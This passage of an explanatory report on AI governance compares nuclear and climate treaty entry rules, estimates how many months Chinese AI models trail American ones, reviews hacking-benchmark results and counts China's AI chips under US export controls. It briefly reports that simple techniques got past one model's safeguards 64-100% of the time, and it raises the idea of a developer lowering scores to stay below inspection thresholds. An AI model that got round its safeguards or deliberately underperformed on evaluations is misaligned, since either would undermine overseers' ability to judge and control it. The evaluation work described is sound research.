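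| State | First test | Step towards inclusion | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | Co-author of the partial test ban, 1963 | 14 years |
| France | February 1960 | Joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty, August 1992 | 32 years |
| China | October 1964 | Eligible as a nuclear-weapon state, 1968 | under 4 years |
| China | October 1964 | Takes its UN seat, 1971 | 7 years |
| China | October 1964 | Joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty, March 1992 | 27 years |
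| India | May 1974 | Receives a nuclear trade waiver, September 2008 | 34 years |

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested a device before 1967. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons, which it has never done. After the test, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict nuclear trade, and India was largely cut off for three decades. The group exempted it in 2008, after a deal with the United States under which India put its civilian reactors under inspection, kept its military ones outside, and repeated a promise not to test. India still has no vote in the group. A fixed cut-off makes each state's status clear early, but it can't accommodate a state that develops the capability later, and governments eventually had to make an exception for India.

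The delays left Western governments worrying for years that Chinese nuclear assistance was helping other countries towards a bomb. Bollfrass found that stricter international inspections tended to make intelligence estimates more accurate, so the delays also left these governments less well informed. If something similar holds for AI, admitting a rival to a regime early should make the rival's progress easier to forecast afterwards.

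### Thresholds written into treaties

Most large treaties take effect only once enough countries have ratified them, and negotiators have defined "enough" in quite different ways.

| Treaty | Condition for taking effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | United States, Britain, Soviet Union and 40 others | in force after 20 months |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | 11 members with two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals | in force after 15 months |
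| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | all 44 states on a list | never in force |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate (1997) | 55 countries, including industrialised ones with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | in force after 7 years |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | 55 countries with 55% of world emissions | in force after 11 months |

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 listed states ratify it, all of which had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. Britain, China and Russia wanted India, Pakistan and Israel bound before the treaty applied to anyone, but the requirement gave each of the 44 a veto. India objected to it as an attempt at coercion and has never signed. At the end of 2023, nine ratifications were missing, including those of the United States and China, which had both signed, and Russia, which had withdrawn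 its own. The treaty has still done some good. Its monitoring stations operate, and in the 25 years after the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998, only North Korea tested. But nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

A threshold based on share of emissions is more flexible, but it can also make one country indispensable. The United States produced 36.1% of the emissions that counted for Kyoto, and Russia 17.4%. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the other countries could not reach the required 55% without Russia, because together they had only 46.5%. This gave Russia leverage, and it obtained larger credits for its forests and European support for joining the World Trade Organization before ratifying in 2004. China ratified Kyoto but had no emissions target, and its emissions did not count towards the threshold. The protocol therefore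 took effect without limiting a country that was about to become the largest emitter.

The Paris Agreement's threshold for entering into force counted every country's emissions. China and the United States, with about 38% of the world total between them, joined together in September 2016, and the agreement was in force two months later. Its undemanding terms helped a lot, since each country sets its own target. An entry threshold applies only once, so the agreement has stayed in force even though the United States has since left twice.

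The same arithmetic applies to an AI treaty. If the UN panel's rough estimates are right, the United States has 75% of supercomputing power and China has 15%. A treaty that required its members to hold 80% of that power would then need the United States but not China to take effect, while a 90% threshold would require both.

### Why a minimum helps, and when it is a bluff

The economist Scott Barrett showed in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) why treaties that nobody can enforce tend to stay small when cooperation would bring the largest gains. In a simplified example with ten identical countries, cutting pollution costs a country 3.5 units and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If four countries cut, each comes out 0.5 ahead. If one of them left, the other three would lose by continuing and would stop, so nobody leaves. A fifth country would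 get 1.5 by joining but gets 4 from the others' cuts by staying out. The treaty therefore stops at four members, although each of the ten countries would be 6.5 better off with full participation than with no treaty.

If a minimum participation clause requires all ten countries to join before the treaty takes effect, a country that refuses gets nothing instead of a free ride, so joining becomes the better option. Barrett objects that the threat to abandon the treaty isn't believable. If nine have signed and the tenth refuses, the nine would still gain 5.5 each by going ahead, and the tenth knows it. The nine would be tempted to rewrite the clause, and the tenth would then get a benefit of 9 without contributing.

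In the model in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carlo Carraro, Carmen Marchiori and Sonia Oreffice, 2009), countries first choose the minimum number of members a treaty needs to take effect, then decide whether to sign. They settle on a minimum that produces a larger treaty, though some still stay out. Even countries that don't intend to sign vote for the minimum, because they benefit when more countries join. So a country's support for a minimum in negotiations is weak evidence that it will join.

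Requiring every country to join makes more sense when one holdout can ruin the result than when each country's effort adds a little to the total, as with emissions. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett uses smallpox eradication as an example of the first kind, since a single infected country could reinfect the rest. If the benefit in the ten-country example arrived only when all ten acted, nine countries would pay 3.5 each for nothing, so their threat to abandon the treaty would be believable and requiring everyone would make sense. An AI regime meant to stop the release of a dangerous open-weight model is close to this case, since any one capable state could release such a model. This is a good argument for including China, but it assumes that China values the benefit more than the freedom to release the model. India preferred its freedom to test, and the clause gave the other 43 states no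 way to change its mind.

Barrett's work on trade measures suggests what might bring outside powers into an agreement. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, so staying out became expensive once enough countries had joined. The minimum participation requirement assured early joiners that they would not be alone. In 1990, members also agreed to a fund to help cover poorer countries' costs. China joined in 1991, less than four years after the protocol's adoption, and India followed in 1992. Money and lost trade worked much faster than two decades of argument over nuclear weapons. But the problem was also much easier, because no country's security depended on the chemicals and substitutes existed.

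### Where the nuclear analogy fails

A nuclear test settles the question of whether a country can build a bomb. On 3 September 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all caused by natural events such as earthquakes. Within three weeks, American and British scientists agreed that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb. Nuclear capability was not always this visible. The United States was slow to discover Israel's programme, and Israel has never acknowledged a test. But no event comparable to a nuclear test shows that an AI model has become dangerous. Testers have to choose a benchmark and a score, and a developer may keep its best model private, so two honest forecasters can disagree about whether the event they forecast has happened.

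The threshold for being a nuclear power also stayed fixed. A bomb of the 1945 type is still a nuclear weapon, so negotiators in 1968 could sort states by whether they had tested one before a set date. The AI frontier moves constantly. The shortest delay in the table, between China's first test and its eligibility for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, was about 44 months. If the capacity of AI agents kept doubling every four to seven months, it would grow roughly 80-fold in that time at the slower rate and 2,000-fold at the faster. A list of "AI-weapon states" would be out of date before enough countries had ratified it. The historical delays are therefore most useful as evidence of how slowly governments move, and are a poor guide to how quickly they need to act on AI.

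Private companies build most advanced AI and sell it to the public, whereas states ran the nuclear programmes. A government that joins an AI regime therefore also has to get its companies to comply, and those companies lose customers if they hold a model back. China's nuclear programme at Lop Nur faced no real equivalent of this commercial pressure.

The other large difference is that AI models can be copied. Soviet spies stole bomb designs, and knowing that a bomb was possible helped every later nuclear state, but each still had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. Inspectors could look for the plants and count the material. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets a finished product. China still controlled its warheads when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, but a developer that joins an AI regime late may already have released its most dangerous model to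 the whole world.

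## Measure how far the rival's models trail

AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test that would reveal what a country can do, so testers infer it from the benchmark scores of the country's models and convert the scores into months. Their 2026 estimates of China's lag range from about six weeks to eight months. A safety measure that needs a six-month lead would have to include China if the lag is six weeks, but not if it is eight months. Most of the spread comes from what each tester chose to measure, so we can judge which estimates deserve more weight.

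### From test scores to months

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used item response theory, a method from exam design, treating AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The method estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty together, from the full record of who solved what. Examiners need this to compare students who took different exams, because a student who solved 70% of one exam may have had easier questions than a student who solved 60% of another.

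In CAISI's version, the chance that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ),

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is higher by 1, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95%. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. For V4 Pro the results covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five subjects, and CAISI gave each subject equal weight.

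CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and V4 Pro's are 1 to 14, so V4 Pro succeeds about 7% of the time. On an easier task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, V4 Pro succeeds about 88% of the time, so the same gap in ability is harder to notice.

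The scores on individual benchmarks follow this pattern:

| Benchmark | Type of task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (held-out) | rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing reported bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
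| GPQA-Diamond | graduate science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | school competition maths | 100% | 92% | 97% |

The two models' odds of solving the hacking puzzles differ about fivefold, well short of fourteenfold. The gap is smaller partly because a benchmark mixes tasks that both models solve with tasks that neither can, which brings their average scores closer. V4 Pro's 32% is also an estimate from a subset of the puzzles.

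The last step converts the gap in points into a lag in months. CAISI plots each model's score against its release date and fits a straight line through each country's record-setting models. The lag is the time since the American line passed the score that the Chinese line has just reached. V4 Pro's lag can be checked against GPT-5, which performs about as well and which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, a little over eight months before V4 Pro.

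By the same figures, the American frontier rose roughly 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro is 28 points either way, or about two weeks of progress at that rate, so statistical noise is a small part of the uncertainty. The choice of benchmarks and the weight given to each subject are a much larger part, because the method describes a model with a single ability score. V4 Pro is ahead of Opus 4.6 in competition maths and far behind it in hacking, and a score of 800 averages the two results.

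CAISI has since applied the method to GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model matches GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall ability and Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in hacking ability. The overall lag therefore fell from eight months to six within about two months. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, against V4 Pro's 44%, so the progress evidently came from elsewhere, though I would not read too much into one benchmark.

 

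### Why other estimates differ

Developers' own tests give the smallest gaps. In DeepSeek's published scores, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Developers choose which benchmarks to publish, and they can train on tasks similar to those in public benchmarks. CAISI removes the first problem by committing to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and reduces the second by using held-out tests.

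Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, shows how much the choice of measure matters. It beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. The blogger scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 24 of the 35 covered vision or agents, and none covered hacking or serious mathematics. The blogger then measured K3's lag on two indexes that combine many benchmarks. On the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, the lag was about 1.5 months, or 2.9 months between fitted trend lines. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a form of item response theory, it was about 5.3 months, or 6.1 between trend lines.

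Agent tasks and short coding problems, which Chinese developers have worked hard on, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch's index includes difficult research mathematics, where K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. The longer estimate seems the better measure of general ability, although it relied on a preliminary score that scaling01 calculated from the first available results. If the trends hold, Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never on Epoch's.

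Popularity is an even weaker guide. K3 led every American model on WebDev Arena, where people compare web pages that models have built, but an attractive page is little evidence of whether a model could find a flaw in a bank's software.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It also found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate of the open-weight lag was three months. The seven-month and four-month figures don't show that the lag shrank, because the first compares countries over about three years and the second compares open with closed models over a few months.

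Short-run lags also fluctuate because companies release models at intervals. On Epoch's scale, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 on its release on 7 April 2026. The first American model to score at least that much was GPT-5, which scored 150.0 eight months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out 13 days after GLM-5.1 and scored 151.6. The first American model at that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months before Kimi K2.6. A difference of less than two points therefore cut the lag by three months, although the margin of error on each score is several points wide. A trend line or an average over many releases is safer than a lag based on one pair of models.

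UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking and estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The range reflects two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks ranging from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier and V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence, because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task.

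The newest figures are for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* scores it 55 and ranks it fourth on the company's Intelligence Index. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that it had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on that index. By 4 December the best closed models led it by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). EconoTimes also reported that within 93 days K3.1 Pro had reached a level previously associated with a closed American model, and that the separate Progress Index places it among the strongest open-weight models.

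A forecast question based on such an index has to name the version. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* lists a score of 60 for Z.ai's August model, five points more than K3.1 Pro. These scores can't be compared, because the first comes from version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, which combined nine benchmarks, and the second comes from version 4.3.2, which combines ten, several of them new.

| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
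|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own scores, April 2026 | V4 Pro against American models | about 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro, five subjects | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 months |
| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese against American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
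| Epoch AI | open-weight against closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.5 to 2.9 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, Epoch index | 4.4 to 6.1 months |
| EconoTimes, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro against one closed American model | within 93 days |

Most estimates of the lag that cover many subjects and use tests the developer didn't pick fall between four and eight months, which is the most defensible range for 2026. There is good evidence that the lag is shrinking in hacking, where UK AISI used similar tests in both years, but the evidence for general ability is mixed.

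These are all backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Someone planning a head start needs the forward-looking lag, a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. It can be much longer than the backward-looking one. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match the overall ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a likely range of about nine to 14 months. The backward-looking lag on the same index was five or six months.

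### What the hacking tests found

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview to selected partners, is the clearest real case of a head start, so it matters how soon a Chinese model had similar hacking skill.

In July 2026, no Chinese model seemed close to the leading American models in cyberattack ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after K3's release, reports results on ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model has to build the most powerful attack it can, with partial credit for each stage. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 never reached the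 most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The institutes also ran K3 on the simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models in earlier tests had completed it six and seven times. K3 can therefore attack a small, poorly defended network on its own, though not reliably.

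The institutes called these results preliminary, and Moonshot's hosting arrangements restricted which tests they could run. K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wide. The simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a path to completion. The institutes did not estimate the lag in months. CAISI's earlier results allow a lower bound of 12 weeks, since GPT-5.5 came out that long before K3 and had already scored about 41% on ExploitBench. But GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint one, so small differences between runs mean little.

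Four weeks after K3, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks for safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's self-reported ExploitBench score as 54.4%, against 78.0% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. The original Mythos Preview scored 57% in CAISI's July tests. The GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview scores come from different testers, but they suggest that Z.ai came close to Mythos Preview's skill at building attacks about four months after Anthropic announced it.

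Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, similarly concluded for Anthropic that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026). Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in the meantime, and a repair programme that needed six months would have run out of time. A forecaster who had relied on the K3 result in July would have been wrong within a month, because GLM-5.3 came only 59 days after GLM-5.2.

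Price also affects the danger. UK AISI estimated that one run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. V4 Pro doesn't get as far, but if the attacker can fail in private, only one of those attempts has to succeed.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot then measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights, which makes hacking scores harder to interpret. Even a modest reduction can look like a longer lag. If a developer lowered a model's score on one benchmark from 90% to 80%, the odds of success would fall from 9 to 4. That is a drop of about 140 points on CAISI's scale, or between two and three months of progress at the American frontier's recent pace. The conversion is rough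 because it treats one benchmark as if it were one task.

Maier called the company's account unusually frank for a model launch, but noted that outsiders could not check its numbers until the weights were public. Anyone can now download the weights from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. NIST, whose testing body now signs some releases as CAISSI, had listed no test of the model by early December.

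The cut is welcome, but it means that a hacking score reflects what a developer chose to release as well as what it can build. Moonshot knows how to train the stronger version, and others might recover some of the lost skill by training the public weights on hacking material. A developer could also lower a score for worse reasons, such as staying below a threshold that would bring inspections. The released model's score is the right one for judging what criminals can do next month, while the score before the cut is closer to what China could do in a crisis.

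### Objections to the measurements

Nobody outside CAISI can check a private benchmark, so if PortBench's tasks happened to suit American models, DeepSeek would have no way to show it. But private tests are also the only good protection against models that have already seen the questions. The eight-month gap can't depend entirely on these tests, because the gap on the public hacking puzzles is at least as wide as the gap on PortBench. Any laboratory can run the public tests itself, since V4 Pro is open-weight. GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking problems in UK AISI's separate set of tasks, as it did in CAISI's.

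The second complaint is that CAISI may have a motive to skew its findings. Its mandate includes assessing the AI of America's "adversaries". When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. An agency whose minister makes such claims has a reason to find a wide gap. It may also have a reason to find a narrow one, since a close rival would strengthen the case for tighter export controls.

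CAISI has nonetheless published results that don't suit Lutnick's message. It found V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and it called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. Its estimates also fall within the range that Epoch AI, a non-government body, found for Chinese models. This makes deliberate distortion unlikely, but subtler bias in the choice of subjects is harder to rule out. The best check would be for Chinese testers to run the same benchmarks on the same models and publish their results.

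A more technical problem is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can through better instructions, better tools or more computing time. UK AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. Small changes can have a large effect. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt that Z.ai recommends, the scores were 5 to 10% higher than without it. A rise from 89% to 96% triples the odds of success, which adds about 190 points on CAISI's scale for that subject.

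As precautions, CAISI used the developers' recommended settings for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, gave all models the same computing budgets, and reproduced some of the developers' own scores to rule out faults in its setup. But it switched off the outer safeguards of American models so they would not refuse hacking tasks, and did not remove the refusals trained into Chinese ones. UK AISI found that V4 Pro refused some tasks, and got around this by retrying them. The remaining errors probably make Chinese models look weaker than they are, so the true lag in released models may be somewhat shorter than officially estimated.

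The lag is longer if unreleased American models count. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, according to the company's documentation as scaling01 describes it. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and in June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is a smaller model made from Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview's hacking skill, the lag was almost six months from the first internal use of Mythos Preview, about four from its announcement, and about two from the release of Fable 5.

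Each of these dates suits a different purpose. Partners who repair software start when they get the model, so the April date measures their head start. A government that wants to know who would win a race needs the February date, and also needs to know what Z.ai had been using internally, which nobody outside the company can say. Under the harm test, the American dates don't matter. Anyone who quotes a lag should therefore give the date they measured it from, and treat the public lag as a lower estimate of the gap between the laboratories unless Chinese developers hold their models back for as long as American ones do.

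## Count the rival's computing power and chip supply

Computing power is an earlier sign than benchmark scores of what a country will be able to do, because developers have to install chips months before they can finish training a model on them. China trails the United States by much more in computing power than in benchmark scores. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (which sells its models abroad as Z.ai), was only about six months behind the American frontier.

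Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that pace, a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute is about 20 months behind in chips. A forecaster who looked only at chips would have expected a lag about three times as long as the one CAISI measured for GLM-5.2.

### How analysts count a country's chips

Analysts can't inspect every data centre, so they work from chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* first estimates how many chips of each type Nvidia, Google and other suppliers have sold, mainly from the companies' reported revenue. It converts these counts into H100-equivalents using each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second. It then assigns the chips to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports.

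Every input is uncertain, so the researchers run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a plausible value for each input at random, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The researchers publish the median as their main estimate, with a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the simulation is sound, the true total should fall outside that range about one time in ten.

The count records who owns a chip rather than who uses it, so computing power that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia counts as the cloud company's. It leaves out smuggled chips, and it counts chips when they are delivered, which can be weeks or months before they are running. H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also warns.

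Epoch AI's chip smuggling study, *Diversion and resale* (2026), implies that China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is that smuggling added another 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That puts China's total at about 1.9 million, or between 1.5 and 2.8 million if smuggling was the only uncertainty. OpenAI alone had access to about 1.7 million.

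The same study puts the world stock at around 22 million, which gives China about 9%. Epoch AI's researchers also traced chips through customs records and got a similar answer. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025.

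| What the estimate covers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The 500 largest AI supercomputers (UN panel) | about 75% | about 15% |
| AI compute since 2022, by destination (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% |
| AI compute at the end of 2025, by owner (Epoch AI) | at least 71% | about 6%, or 9% with smuggled chips |

Estimates of the American share barely vary by method, but the highest estimate of the Chinese share is more than double the lowest. A forecast question about "China's share of compute" therefore has to name the series it uses. The lower figures are better for a national total, because the UN panel's estimate covers only the largest sites.

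### The sum for next year's stock

A forecast of the stock follows from simple bookkeeping:

next year's stock = this year's stock − retired chips + legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic output

Computing power rented abroad needs a separate line, since the chips stay in another country and a new American rule can cut off access to them overnight. Here is the sum for the end of 2026, in millions of H100-equivalents:

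| Term | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Less retired chips | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Plus legal imports | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plus smuggled chips | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Plus domestic output | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

The retirement figures are assumptions, kept small because most of these chips are under four years old. The smuggling row reuses Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 480,000 (range 189,000 to 1.3 million). The domestic row comes from Epoch AI's study of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The study's median for 2026 is 880,000. The high value is the study's upper limit, 6% of Nvidia's output, and the low value excludes chips that depend on Chinese-made or newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory. Chips from other Chinese designers would add to the total.

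Uncertainty about smuggling accounts for 2.4 million of the 3.3 million gap between the low and high totals, with 1.3 million in the opening stock and 1.1 million in the new flow. The two errors are unlikely to cancel, because if investigators have been catching a smaller share of smuggled chips than Epoch AI assumes, both the stock and the flow are larger than estimated.

The estimate sets legal imports to zero as a placeholder, because they depend on decisions in Washington and Beijing. The Nvidia H200, which the United States has agreed in principle to sell to China, does as much arithmetic as an H100, so each million sold adds a million to the total. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, considers sales of three million H200s, which would raise the central estimate from 3.2 million to 6.2 million. Smuggling is unlikely to change the estimate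 that much.

The American stock is growing faster. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If 72% go to the United States, the American stock would rise from about 16 million to at least 32 million. China's stock would then be about a tenth as large (range 7% to 17%), down from about an eighth a year earlier.

### What the United States allows

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export office, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits a year later. From November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to sell to Chinese-owned companies based outside China. BIS repeated this requirement in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026),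 so some exporters had probably overlooked it.

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added another round of controls in December 2024. By the time these took effect, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, enough for one to two million Huawei chips. A control can therefore take two years to reduce chip output, so seeing no effect after six months doesn't mean it failed.

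Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the early limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the United States required a licence for it in April 2025. Washington lifted that restriction in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports itself, so legal imports have since depended on both governments.

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would approve sales of the H200, which McGuire calls the most powerful AI chip ever approved for China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS used to presume it would refuse licences for such chips, but now it decides case by case. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a maker can ship to China at most half as much of a product as it ships to US customers, and buyers must screen for unauthorised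 remote users. Nvidia's newer and stronger chips remain off limits.

American permission to sell chips to China has not obviously led to many sales. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that Nvidia was retreating from the Chinese server market while Beijing pushed for self-reliance. Forecasters should treat American approval and Chinese purchases as separate events.

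The latest change, in November 2026, covers rented computing power. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% efficiency, a cluster of that size would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations, so a company would have to exceed the limit to finish a training run of that scale within a year.

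The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected data centres. Those chips would be of little use for training one large model, but they could run many copies of a finished one.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. It formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration never enforced. Morrison Foerster doesn't list the H200 policy among the changes, so case-by-case review presumably continues.

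The November rule may not last in its present form. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February to get a licence or stop. Enforcement also depends on diplomacy. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that President Trump suggested the Commerce Secretary may have delayed restrictions on one suspected smuggler to avoid upsetting relations with China. A bill that has passed the House would write remote access into export law, which would be harder to trade away than a rule.

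### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimated total chip smuggling in two ways, from chips diverted out of legitimate supply chains and from smuggled chips sold in China.

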